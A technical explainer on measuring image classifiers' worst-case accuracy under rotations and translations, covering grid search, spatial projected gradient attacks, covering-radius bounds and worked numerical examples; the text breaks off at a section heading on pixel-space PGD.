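# Grid search and projected gradient attacks as tests of robustness to rotations and translations

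## What worst-case accuracy under rotations and translations measures

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "dog" or "truck". Researchers normally judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled pictures not used to train it. This accuracy doesn't measure whether the classifier would still be right if a dog in one of those pictures were three pixels further left, or if the camera had been tilted slightly.

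Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, found that small neural networks changed their answers after combinations of shifting, rotating and rescaling that a person could hardly see. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017; published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, then fixed a range of shifts and angles and measured how many test images a classifier still gets right under the worst case that a search of that range finds. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, used the same ranges and most of the same method.

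### How software turns and shifts a picture

Three numbers fix one rotation and translation: a horizontal shift δu, a vertical shift δv and an angle θ. These are the transformation parameters. Engstrom and colleagues put the origin at the centre of the picture, rotate about it and then shift, so that the pixel at (u, v) moves to (u′, v′):

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

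A rotation of 30 degrees and a horizontal shift of 3 pixels move a pixel from 10 places right of the centre to (11.66, 5). Rotation moves the outer parts of a picture furthest. On a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, a 30-degree turn moves a corner about 11 pixels, much further than a 3-pixel shift does. *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations* (2026) compensates for this by dividing its rotation scale by half the picture's diagonal, so that one unit of rotation moves a corner about one pixel.

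The point (11.66, 5) lies between pixels, and a digital picture has values only at whole-number positions. Pushing every input pixel forward would also leave some output pixels with no value at all, which is the reason that *Hierarchical Spatial Transformer Network* (2018) gives for working backwards. For each pixel of the new picture, the software computes the point in the old picture that it came from, by undoing the shift and then the rotation:

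u = (u′ − δu) cos θ + (v′ − δv) sin θ

v = −(u′ − δu) sin θ + (v′ − δv) cos θ

It then needs a value at that point. The usual rule is bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels. Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, write the value V at a source point (x, y) as a sum over all pixels (m, n) of the old picture, whose values are U(m, n):

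V = Σ U(m, n) · max(0, 1 − |x − m|) · max(0, 1 − |y − n|)

Only pixels less than one pixel away both horizontally and vertically get weight. At the point (10.3, 7.6), the weights are 0.28 for pixel (10, 7), 0.12 for (11, 7), 0.42 for (10, 8) and 0.18 for (11, 8), which add up to 1. A shift by a whole number of pixels copies values exactly, but most other transformations average neighbouring pixels, so the classifier receives a slightly blurred picture as well as a moved one.

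Rotating or shifting a picture also leaves empty space at the edges, where pixels in the new picture map back to points outside the original. Engstrom and colleagues fill this space with black pixels. They also tried reflecting the picture around its border, and a "black canvas", where they add a black margin to each picture beforehand so that no part of it leaves the frame. *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations* uses border padding, which repeats the nearest edge pixel. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), a study of an image classifier built to tolerate shifts, avoids the gap by using cyclic shifts, in which whatever leaves on one side comes back in on the other. The filling rule changes the classifier's input and can change its accuracy, so a study has to state the rule along with its angles.

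### The attack space and robust accuracy

The evaluator next decides which transformation parameters to allow. This set is the attack space, S. Engstrom and colleagues allow angles up to 30 degrees either way and shifts up to roughly 10% of the image size in each direction. That comes to 3 pixels on MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels) and on CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes, 32 by 32). On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that they use at 299 by 299, they allow 24 pixels, which is nearer 8%. For CIFAR-10:

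S = all (δu, δv, θ) with |δu| ≤ 3, |δv| ≤ 3 and |θ| ≤ 30°

Write f for the classifier, xᵢ for the i-th test image, yᵢ for its correct label, and T(xᵢ; s) for the image after the transformation with parameters s. Then

robust accuracy = the share of test images i for which f(T(xᵢ; s)) = yᵢ for every s in S

This measure is demanding because the classifier must get an image right at every point in S. An image that it gets right at 99.9% of the points counts the same as one that it never gets right.

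Many papers state the same idea in terms of the loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct class. Yang and colleagues define the robust loss as the average, over images, of the highest loss that any allowed transformation produces. The loss changes gradually as the transformation changes, while the classifier's answer switches abruptly between right and wrong, so a search can use changes in the loss as a guide. But a right answer can have a higher loss than a wrong one. Suppose that at one transformation the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and two other classes 0.30 each. The answer is right, and the usual (cross-entropy) loss is −ln 0.40, or 0.92. At another transformation, the correct class gets 0.45 and a single wrong class gets 0.55, so the answer is wrong but the loss is only 0.80. An evaluator who keeps only the transformation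 with the highest loss would miss this error, but can avoid the problem by checking the classifier's answer at every transformation the search visits.

### Why the range is small

The set of all rotations and translations is called a group because doing one after another always gives another member of the set. A fully invariant classifier would give the same answer under every transformation in the group. Yang and colleagues call this too restrictive for image classification. Very large rotations are rare in real pictures (their example is an upside-down tower), and a large enough rotation can change the right answer. A handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees is a 9, so a fully invariant classifier that labeled the original correctly would get the rotated image wrong.

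Studies therefore limit rotations and translations to a range in which people would still give the image the same label. Other tests of worst-case robustness limit an attacker to small changes for the same reason. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, explain that evaluators assume such changes do not change the true class. The limit for rotations is partly a matter of judgement. Yang and colleagues leave it to prior knowledge of the application, but suggest it could be set by experiment, by finding the range of angles over which people take about the same time to label an image.

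The search range is centered on the test image, which may already be tilted. If the camera was tilted by 20 degrees, a further 30 degrees in the same direction puts the object 50 degrees from upright. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows where a given image lies in its natural range, and they accept that the search may go somewhat beyond that range.

A classifier can also be invariant over a range of rotations and translations without being correct over it. One that labels every image "cat" is perfectly invariant, but its robust accuracy is only the share of cats in the test set.

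### What other accuracy figures leave out

Natural accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets right. Random accuracy is its accuracy when each image receives one transformation drawn at random from S. Robust accuracy cannot exceed natural accuracy, because S includes leaving the image unchanged. It cannot exceed random accuracy either, because an image classified correctly under every transformation in S is classified correctly under whichever one is drawn. Random accuracy can be higher or lower than natural accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 classifier on randomly rotated and translated images, and it scored 90.02% on unaltered images and 90.92% on randomly transformed ones.

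The gap between random and worst-case accuracy can be large. A standard MNIST classifier in the same study had a natural accuracy of 99.31% and a random accuracy of 94.23%, but it got only 26.02% of the images right at every transformation the researchers tried. Carlini and colleagues explain in general terms why random testing misses such failures. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing it.

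Some studies plot accuracy against the size of the transformation. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) does this for shifts, rotations and changes of scale, and two of its networks keep an accuracy above 0.62 at a rotation of 20 degrees. Each point on such a curve is the accuracy when every test image is transformed by the same amount. A network may misclassify one image at 8 degrees and another at 15, so the share of images it classifies correctly at every angle can be well below the lowest point on the curve.

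*Manitest* takes a different approach and looks for the smallest transformation that changes the classifier's answer. For an image I, Fawzi and Frossard define the score

Δ(I; f) = the minimum of d(e, τ) / ‖I‖ over transformations τ with f(I after τ) ≠ f(I)

Here e is the transformation that does nothing, ‖I‖ is the overall magnitude of the image's pixel values, and d measures how far the image has changed. The distance d, known as the geodesic distance, adds up the small changes along the shortest path of intermediate images. Simply subtracting the transformed image's pixels from the original's would be less informative, because once an object no longer overlaps its old position, a slight shift and a large one can give the same difference. The algorithm works outward from the unaltered image in steps of half a pixel for shifts and 9 degrees for rotations, and stops when the classifier's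 answer first changes. The average of Δ over many images is the classifier's invariance score.

Fawzi and Frossard used this score to show that a more accurate classifier can be less invariant. On MNIST, a convolutional network with 0.7% test error scored 1.7 for translations, while a classifier built on fixed mathematical filters (a scattering transform) had 0.8% error and scored 2.1. The score can't be converted into robust accuracy, because it compares the classifier's answers with its own first answer rather than the correct label, and because it averages distances. For example, if one classifier changes its answer on two images at distances 1 and 5, and another changes its answer on both at distance 3, both score 3. But an attack that can reach distance 2 fools the first classifier on one of the two images and the second on neither.

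### Why every attack gives an upper bound

The attack space contains infinitely many transformations, so no one can test them all one by one. An attack is any procedure that tries some of them and looks for an error. Three attacks recur in this literature:

- Grid search picks a fixed list of values for each transformation parameter and tries every combination.
- Spatial PGD (projected gradient descent, run here as ascent) starts from a random transformation and repeatedly changes the three parameters in the direction that raises the loss, moving back to the edge of the attack space whenever a step leaves it.
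- Worst-of-k draws k transformations at random and keeps the one with the highest loss.

Call Aᵢ the set of transformations that an attack tries on image i, and call the share of images on which it finds no error the attack's accuracy. The proof that this figure is an upper bound takes two lines:

1. If the classifier is right on image i at every point of S, it is right at every point of Aᵢ, because Aᵢ lies inside S.
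2. So every image that counts towards robust accuracy also survives the attack, and robust accuracy ≤ the attack's accuracy.

When two attacks report different accuracies for the same model, test images and attack space, both figures are at or above the true worst-case accuracy, so the lower one is closer to it. Work on other kinds of image change relies on the same principle. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) state it in terms of loss, where any attack gives a lower bound on the true worst-case risk. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) ranks attacks by the robust accuracy they find, counting the attack with the lowest figure as the strongest.

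A made-up test set of ten images shows how this works. The entries are the numbers of images that the classifier gets right.

| Images | Unaltered | One random draw | Attack A | Attack B | A and B together | All of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6–8 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
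| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% | 70% | 50% | 40% | 30% |

The true robust accuracy is 30%. Attack A gives an estimate of 70% and attack B gives 50%, so B is closer, but B missed the error on image 4, which A found. Counting an image as wrong if either attack breaks it lowers the estimate to 40%. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, calls this attack bundling and recommends it over reporting the single best attack. In his extreme case, each of n attacks breaks a different one of n images, so each attack alone gives an error rate of 1/n, although the true rate is 100%. Image 9 survives both attacks in the table, so their results don't show that it is vulnerable.

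The size of the remaining gap is therefore unknown without a better attack or a proof, and it can be large. PixelDefend, a defence against small pixel changes, kept 75% of CIFAR-10 images correct in its original evaluation. Uesato and colleagues brought that below 10% with a stronger attack.

The accuracies reported by two attacks are comparable only if both attacks search the same range of transformations and fill empty pixels in the same way. A search that goes out to 40 degrees may report an accuracy below the robust accuracy for 30 degrees, and a different filling rule changes the images. Even a single attack can rank two models wrongly. If it reports 50% for one classifier and 60% for another, the true values could be 45% and 20%, and the classifier that looked better would be the worse one.

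## Grid search and the transformations it skips

Grid search uses only the classifier's answers, so an evaluator can run it without any access to the network's internals. Once the evaluator has listed every combination of the chosen parameter values, the search follows these steps for each test image:

1. Take the next combination (δu, δv, θ), build the transformed image and run the classifier on it.
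2. If the answer differs from the correct label, record the combination, count the image as an error and go on to the next image.
3. If the answer is right, return to step 1. If no combinations remain, count the image as correct.

Grid accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every transformation in the grid. The search can therefore stop at an image's first error without changing this figure. Stopping early saves time only on images that fail, since the others must be tested on the whole grid.

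Answering some questions requires testing every grid point on every image. Yang and colleagues looked for the misclassified transformation with the highest loss, so they couldn't stop at the first error. Engstrom and colleagues counted how many grid points fooled the classifier on each image. Most images had only a few such points, but a significant fraction had errors at 20% or more of the points.

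Both groups use a grid of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, which makes 775 images for every test image. Engstrom and colleagues space the values equally across the attack space. The middle horizontal shift, vertical shift and angle are all zero, so the grid includes the unaltered image.

Testing the 25 shifts and the 31 angles separately would take far less computation than the full grid, but it would miss many errors. The standard MNIST classifier of Engstrom and colleagues got 89.80% of test images right under every shift without rotation, and 70.98% right under every rotation without a shift. Both groups are within the 99.31% that it got right unaltered, so they overlap in at least 89.80 + 70.98 − 99.31 = 61.47% of the test set. Only 26.02% of test images were classified correctly across the full grid. Therefore, at least 35% were misclassified only when a shift and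 a rotation were combined.

### How far apart the grid points are

With 31 evenly spaced angles from −30 to 30 degrees, neighbouring angles are 2 degrees apart, so every angle in the attack space is within 1 degree of a tested one. Rotating a picture by φ moves a point at distance R from the centre by 2R sin(φ/2). The corners therefore move farthest, and a 1-degree rotation moves them by more pixels in a larger picture.

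| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture size in pixels | 28 × 28 | 32 × 32 | 299 × 299 |
| Gap between tested shifts | 1.5 pixels | 1.5 pixels | 12 pixels |
| Gap between tested angles | 2° | 2° | 2° |
| Distance from centre to corner pixel | 19.1 pixels | 21.9 pixels | 210.7 pixels |
| Corner movement in half an angle step | 0.33 pixels | 0.38 pixels | 3.7 pixels |
| Longest distance to the nearest tested shift | 1.1 pixels | 1.1 pixels | 8.5 pixels |

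The last row gives the diagonal distance from a point midway between four tested shifts to any of them. On the two small datasets, the grid comes within about a pixel of every shift and within half a pixel of every rotation. On ImageNet, the same 775 points cover a much larger range of pixel movements, so a corner of the image can be about 12 pixels from where the nearest grid point would put it.

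Grid search misses an error if the region of parameters that causes it lies entirely between grid points. Suppose a classifier gets one CIFAR-10 image wrong only for angles within a 1-degree interval and shifts within a 0.75-pixel interval in each direction. If the region's position is random, it contains a grid point with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in eight. For an ImageNet region of 1 degree by 3 by 3 pixels, the probability is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.25, or one in 32. Engstrom and colleagues marked the angles that fool an ImageNet classifier for 50 random images, and found that the angles for a given image often form several separate groups with correct answers in between. Their plot includes only the angles in the grid, so it can't show any group that falls between two of them.

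Of the grid's 775 points, 514 have at least one parameter at its limit, and only 3 × 3 × 29 = 261 lie in the interior of the attack space. This helps the search if the largest transformations cause the most errors, but it leaves the interior thinly covered. On CIFAR-10, for example, the unrotated points include shifts of 1.5 and 3 pixels but none of 1 or 2 pixels. The 1.5-pixel shifts also blur the image slightly, unlike whole-pixel shifts.

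### The guarantee a grid can give

A grid can yield a proof about the points between its own points if the loss changes slowly enough. Write g(s) for the loss on one image after the transformation with parameters s. Suppose that two numbers are known:

- L is a limit on how fast the loss changes, so that |g(s) − g(t)| ≤ L · d(s, t) for any two points s and t in the attack space, where d is the distance between them.
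- r is the covering radius of the grid, so that every point of the attack space lies within distance r of some grid point.

Let s* be the transformation with the highest loss, and let t be the grid point nearest to it. Then

g(s*) ≤ g(t) + L · d(s*, t) ≤ (highest loss on the grid) + L · r

The true maximum therefore exceeds the grid's maximum by at most L times r.

When the classifier is wrong, some other class has at least as much probability as the correct one. The correct class then has a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.693. If the highest loss on the grid plus L · r is below 0.693, the classifier is right on that image for every transformation in the attack space.

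The distance d has to combine pixels and degrees. One reasonable choice is to measure rotation by how far it moves a corner, and to take the square root of the summed squares of the three differences. The point furthest from the grid then lies half a step away in all three parameters:

- CIFAR-10: r = √(0.75² + 0.75² + 0.38²) = 1.13 pixels
- ImageNet: r = √(6² + 6² + 3.68²) = 9.25 pixels

If an image's highest loss on the grid is 0.10, the classifier gives the correct class a probability of at least 0.90 at every grid point. The proof then works only if L · r is below 0.593. This requires L to be below about 0.53 per pixel of movement on CIFAR-10 and below 0.064 on ImageNet, so an ImageNet classifier would have to be extremely smooth to meet the condition.

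A finite L exists for bilinear interpolation and an ordinary network, because small changes in the parameters produce small changes in the picture and in the network's output. But evaluators rarely know its value. L is the steepest slope anywhere in the attack space, including the parts no one has tested, so finding it is much like searching for the highest loss. An evaluator can measure slopes between grid points, but the steepest of these only gives a lower bound on L. A sharp peak between two grid points would make the true L much larger without changing the measurements. Some methods estimate L or bound it from the network's weights. Without such a bound, grid accuracy remains an upper limit with an unknown error.

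### What a grid with ten times as many points found

Yang and colleagues tested the same classifiers with the 775-point grid and with a grid of 10 × 10 × 75 = 7,500 points, on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-100 (small colour pictures in 100 classes). All of the classifiers trained on transformed images, each chosen during training as the worst of ten random draws. In the table, "worst only" classifiers trained on these images alone, while "mixed" classifiers also trained on the unaltered images. "Mixed, with penalty" adds a term to the training loss that grows with the difference between the network's outputs for the two versions of an image.

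| Dataset | Training | 775 points | 7,500 points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Mixed | 88.83% | 88.02% | 0.81 |
| SVHN | Worst only | 89.75% | 89.29% | 0.46 |
| SVHN | Mixed, with penalty | 92.17% | 91.79% | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixed | 68.14% | 65.69% | 2.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst only | 70.35% | 68.28% | 2.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixed, with penalty | 75.89% | 74.58% | 1.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mixed | 35.93% | 33.62% | 2.31 |
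| CIFAR-100 | Worst only | 38.21% | 36.04% | 2.17 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mixed, with penalty | 49.30% | 47.95% | 1.35 |

Yang and colleagues call these reductions minor and use the smaller grid for everything else to save computation. This is defensible for their purposes because the three training methods keep the same order on every dataset. But a 2-point difference is as large as some of the gaps between methods reported in this field. The coarse grid also overstates the robustness of some classifiers more than others. On CIFAR-10, the penalty's advantage over mixed training grows from 7.75 points with the coarser grid to 8.89 with the finer one.

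The comparison also understates what the two grids could find together. If the finer grid is equally spaced over the same range, its shifts are 0.67 pixels apart:

−3, −2.33, −1.67, −1, −0.33, 0.33, 1, 1.67, 2.33, 3

The finer grid has an even number of equally spaced shifts from −3 to 3 pixels along each axis, so it omits zero and shares only −3 and 3 with the coarser grid. Its 75 angles are 0.81 degrees apart, and only −30, 0 and 30 degrees are also among the coarser grid's 31 angles. The grids therefore have 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 points in common, and the finer one does not include the unaltered image. An image that fails only at one of the coarser grid's other 763 points would count as correct on the finer grid. The differences in the table are net figures, and counting an image as wrong if it fails on either grid would give an accuracy equal to or lower than each grid gives alone.

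Halving every gap in the standard grid avoids this problem. The resulting grid of 9 × 9 × 61 = 4,941 points contains all 775 points of the standard grid, so the measured accuracy can only stay the same or fall, and any fall comes from errors that the coarser search missed. The new grid is also smaller than the 7,500-point grid, though its gaps of 0.75 pixels and 1 degree are slightly wider.

None of this tests the grid on ImageNet, where the covering radius is about eight times as large. It also provides little evidence about classifiers trained in the standard way, because the density of the grid matters most for classifiers that do well on it. The standard CIFAR-10 classifier of Engstrom and colleagues has a grid accuracy of 2.80%, so a perfect search could lower its accuracy by at most 2.80 points.

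### When an evaluator can check every case

A finite search can cover some attack spaces completely. If an attacker may only shift a picture by whole pixels, a limit of 3 pixels in each direction allows 7 × 7 = 49 shifts, and trying all of them gives the exact robust accuracy for that attack space. A limit of 24 pixels allows 49 × 49 = 2,401 shifts.

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, extended this idea to rotations with a system called VeriVis. It rounds each rotated position to the nearest pixel, which is simpler than bilinear interpolation. When the image rotates by θ, a pixel that starts 10 places to the right of the centre moves to (10 cos θ, 10 sin θ). Rounding keeps it at (10, 0) until its height reaches half a pixel, at 2.87 degrees. It then jumps up one row and stays there until 8.63 degrees. Every pixel has a list of such angles,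 and between two neighbouring angles on the combined list no pixel jumps, so the picture does not change.

VeriVis computes the jump angles for every pixel, pools them, sorts them and runs the classifier once for each resulting picture. Pei and colleagues call these angles critical parameter values. If the classifier's answer is acceptable at all of them, it is acceptable at every angle in the range, so the method doesn't need a bound on L. No finite L exists under this rule, because the picture, and with it the loss, changes in sudden jumps.

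For rotations of up to 2 degrees either way, Pei and colleagues' table gives lists of at most 8,370 angles for a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, 95,496 for 224 by 224 and 225,552 for 299 by 299. (Their introduction gives 95,496 for the largest size, but a rough count of the jumps agrees with the table.) The standard grid has three angles in this range. If the number of jumps grows in proportion to the range, 30 degrees either way would require over 3 million angles for one 299 by 299 ImageNet picture, even without shifts. For combined transformations, VeriVis tries every pairing of the values on the separate lists, which multiplies the number of pictures again.

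Pei and colleagues found that, within these 2 degrees, an Inception-v3 network changed its top answer at an average of 45,643 angles per image, about a fifth of the maximum number on the list. That average comes from only ten images, and rounding leaves jagged edges that bilinear interpolation would smooth. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that three angles can represent the range.

This exactness does not apply to the experiments of Engstrom and colleagues or Yang and colleagues. Both use bilinear interpolation, which makes pixel values change continuously with the angle, so there is no short list of distinct images to check. A classifier that is correct at every critical angle under rounding could still misclassify one of the interpolated images.

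### Shifts inside the 12-pixel gaps on ImageNet

Whether a 12-pixel gap is too wide depends on how much a classifier's prediction varies over smaller shifts. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) made two versions of each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, differing only by a one-pixel shift, and checked whether the network's top prediction changed. When they cropped both versions from the original photograph, the prediction changed for between 5% and 14% of the pictures, depending on the network. When they shrank the picture and placed it on a black background, it changed for between 11% and 29%. These rates are for one arbitrary shift, and the worst of several would change the prediction more often.

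The higher rates come partly from the unusual size of the shrunken pictures. Azulay and Weiss found that networks handle shifts well on pictures that resemble their training images, such as a centred close-up of a dog's face, and badly on others. For the least typical pictures, the rate approached 30% even without shrinking. A coarse grid is therefore likely to miss more errors on atypical photographs than on typical ones.

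They also measured the change in the probability that the network gave to its top class. For crops of the original photograph, the average change was about 0.04 in three of the networks. At a probability of 0.9, a drop of this size raises the loss by about 0.04, which is already close to the limit of 0.064 per pixel in the ImageNet example above. L must bound the steepest change anywhere in the attack space, which will be far larger than the average.

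The cause that Azulay and Weiss identify, subsampling, bears directly on the grid. Most convolutional networks save computation by keeping only every second value in some of their layers. If a layer responds only when an eye is exactly at the centre of the patch it examines, its response to an eye at an even-numbered pixel survives subsampling. A shift of one pixel moves the response to an odd-numbered position, and the network discards it. A shift by a multiple of the subsampling factor has no such effect, because the whole pattern of responses moves with the image. In one network Azulay and Weiss studied, the subsampling factors multiply to 60, so exact invariance should hold for only one in 60² whole-pixel shifts.

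All the shifts on the ImageNet grid are multiples of 12 pixels. Engstrom and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which halves its resolution five times. Because 12 and 24 are multiples of 4, shifting the image by either amount only moves the pattern that remains after the first two halvings by a whole number of positions, except near the edges. The grid leaves out the three quarters of whole-pixel shifts in a given direction that are not multiples of 4, so its shifts may be milder than most others of similar size. The 31 angles partly compensate, since a rotation moves different parts of the picture by different fractions of a pixel.

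More recent networks still have this weakness, though some to a lesser degree. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, simulated a slight turn of the camera by moving a 224-pixel frame across a 256-pixel picture, so that new scenery rather than black padding enters on one side. They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures in which the object always stays inside the frame. The table gives the share of pictures whose label stays the same under every whole-pixel shift up to the limit.

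| Network | 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 5 pixels | 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.45% | 78.16% | 74.08% | 69.78% |
| open-CLIP | 85.37% | 74.55% | 69.40% | 65.25% |
| DINOv2 | 93.45% | 88.50% | 86.26% | 84.16% |
| AFC | 97.28% | 93.67% | 91.11% | 87.67% |

Open-CLIP and DINOv2 learned from very large image collections, and AFC is a convolutional network built to be invariant to cyclic shifts. Every shift in the table is smaller than 12 pixels, so the ImageNet grid would test none of them except the zero shift. A random shift of at most 9 pixels changes ResNet-50's label only 8% of the time, but 30% of the pictures have at least one shift in that range that changes it. Pei and colleagues found similar instability on their ten images. Of the 400 whole-pixel shifts they count within 10 pixels, an average of 40 changed Inception-v3's answer and 197 changed Xception's.

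These shares are not error rates, because a label can also change from one wrong class to another or from wrong to right. In Shifman and Weiss's experiments, ResNet-50 classified 76.74% of pictures correctly, so about 23% were wrong at the start. Assuming that the two measurements used similar pictures, between 7% and 30% of pictures went from right to wrong, with the lower figure applying if the label changed on every picture that was wrong at the start. Relative to picture size, a shift of 9 pixels in a 224-pixel picture equals a shift of 12 pixels, a full grid step, in a 299-pixel one. But a shift of 5 pixels, which equals less than 7 in the larger picture, already changes the label of 26% of the pictures.

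The 12-pixel gap is therefore too wide for the ImageNet grid accuracies to closely estimate robust accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues report 60.42% accuracy for their standard ImageNet classifier when they search over shifts alone, and the true figure could well be several points lower. The full grid's overestimate is harder to judge, because many of the images that fail under a skipped shift will also fail at one of the 775 tested combinations.

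For shifts alone, an evaluator can close most of the gap by trying all 2,401 whole-pixel shifts, about three times as many images as the standard grid uses, but this leaves out fractional shifts. *Alias-Free ViT* presents a design that targets both kinds, on the premise that vision transformers, a newer type of network, are more sensitive to small shifts than standard convolutional networks. A grid that was barely adequate for the networks of 2019 may be even less adequate for vision transformers.

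## Projected gradient attacks on transformation parameters

An evaluator fixes the points of a grid in advance. Spatial PGD instead chooses each new transformation from the slope of the loss at the previous one, in the hope of reaching an error after trying only a small part of the attack space. It needs access to the network's internals to compute that slope. For each test image, the search runs as follows:

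1. Draw a starting point (δu, δv, θ) at random from the attack space.
2. Build the transformed image, run the classifier on it and compute the loss for the correct label.
3. Compute the gradient, which consists of three numbers: the change in loss per unit of horizontal shift, of vertical shift and of angle.
4. Move each parameter a short way in the direction that raises the loss.
5. If a parameter has passed its limit, set it back to the limit.
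6. Return to step 2 until the fixed number of steps runs out.

Step 5 is the "projection" in the method's name. Each parameter has its own limits, so clipping each one separately gives the nearest point in the attack space.

### From the loss back to the angle

Step 3 uses the chain rule. Backpropagation, the procedure that also computes gradients during training, gives the change in loss per unit change in each pixel value of the transformed image. The interpolation formula then gives the change in each pixel value per unit of angle. If Vₚ is the value of output pixel p, then

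∂loss/∂θ = Σ (∂loss/∂Vₚ) · (∂Vₚ/∂θ)

where the sum runs over all output pixels and, in a colour picture, over the three colour channels. The same formula holds for δu and δv.

The second factor comes from the way the software builds the picture. Let (x, y) be the source point of the output pixel at (u′, v′), which the software finds by undoing the shift and then the rotation. Differentiating either coordinate with respect to θ gives the other one, apart from a sign:

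∂x/∂θ = −(u′ − δu) sin θ + (v′ − δv) cos θ = y

∂y/∂θ = −(u′ − δu) cos θ − (v′ − δv) sin θ = −x

A small turn therefore moves the source point at right angles to the line that joins it to the centre. The value V depends on the angle only through x and y, so

∂V/∂θ = y · ∂V/∂x − x · ∂V/∂y

For the two remaining slopes, take the source point (10.3, 7.6), and suppose that the surrounding pixels have these values on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

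| | Column 10 | Column 11 | Column 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Row 8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Only columns 10 and 11 matter at this point. Moving right changes the value by 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 per pixel along row 7 and by 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 along row 8. The point is 0.6 of the way from row 7 to row 8, so ∂V/∂x = 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.22. In the same way, ∂V/∂y = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × (−0.1) = 0.11. The slope with respect to the angle is then

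∂V/∂θ = 7.6 × 0.22 − 10.3 × 0.11 = 0.539 per radian, or 0.0094 per degree

For a turn of 0.3 degrees, this predicts that the pixel brightens by 0.0028. The exact figure is 0.0034. The two differ because the slope changes slightly during the turn.

### Why the slope jumps between pixels

Bilinear interpolation keeps the pixel value continuous, but not its slope. Suppose that the source point of another output pixel crosses column 11 at a height of 7.6. Just before the crossing, ∂V/∂x depends on columns 10 and 11 and equals 0.22. Just after it, columns 11 and 12 determine the slope:

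∂V/∂x = 0.4 × (0.1 − 0.6) + 0.6 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.32

The value V is 0.54 and the vertical slope is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 on both sides of the crossing. But ∂V/∂θ falls from 7.6 × 0.22 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.77 to 7.6 × (−0.32) + 11 × 0.1 = −1.33 per radian, so the pixel brightens as the angle approaches the crossing and darkens after it. At the crossing, the derivative does not exist, and the software uses the slope from one side.

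These crossings are frequent. Per radian of rotation, a source point at (x, y) crosses about |y| columns and |x| rows. Both average 8 over a 32 by 32 pixel image, which gives 1,024 × 16 crossings per radian, or nearly 300 per degree. Most of them barely change the slope of the loss, since each affects one pixel. In a shift without rotation, however, all the source points reach pixel positions at the same moment, so every pixel's slope can jump at once whenever the shift passes a whole number of pixels. The unaltered image, with a shift of zero, is one of these points, but a random start almost never lands exactly on one.

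### One update in numbers

The gradient gives a direction for each parameter, but implementations differ in how far they move the parameter in that direction. Many attacks use only the sign of the gradient, so every parameter with a nonzero gradient moves by its full step size. Others multiply the step size by the gradient itself, so a parameter moves further where the loss is steeper.

Suppose the search on a CIFAR-10 image has reached a horizontal shift of 2.98 pixels, a vertical shift of −1.20 pixels and an angle of 12 degrees. The step sizes are 0.03 pixels for each shift and 0.3 degrees for the angle.

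| | Horizontal shift | Vertical shift | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current value | 2.98 | −1.20 | 12.0° |
| Slope of the loss | 0.40 per pixel | −0.10 per pixel | 0.02 per degree |
| After a sign step | 3.01 | −1.23 | 12.3° |
| After clipping | 3.00 | −1.23 | 12.3° |
| After a raw gradient step | 2.992 | −1.203 | 12.006° |

The sign step moves the horizontal shift past its limit of 3 pixels, and projection brings it back to 3. If the loss still rises with a larger shift at the next step, the shift stays at 3 while the other two parameters continue to change. The raw gradient step stays inside the attack space, but it rotates the picture by only 0.006 degrees, a fiftieth of the rotation from the sign step.

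The size of a raw gradient step also depends on the units. A slope of 0.02 per degree is 1.15 per radian. With a step size of 0.01, an implementation in degrees rotates the image by 0.0002 degrees, while one in radians rotates it by 0.0115 radians, or 0.66 degrees. The second step is about 3,300 times as long, although the classifier, the image and the nominal step size are the same. Sign steps do not depend on the slope's units, but the evaluator must still choose one step size in pixels for translation and another in degrees for rotation.

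### How this differs from PGD on pixels

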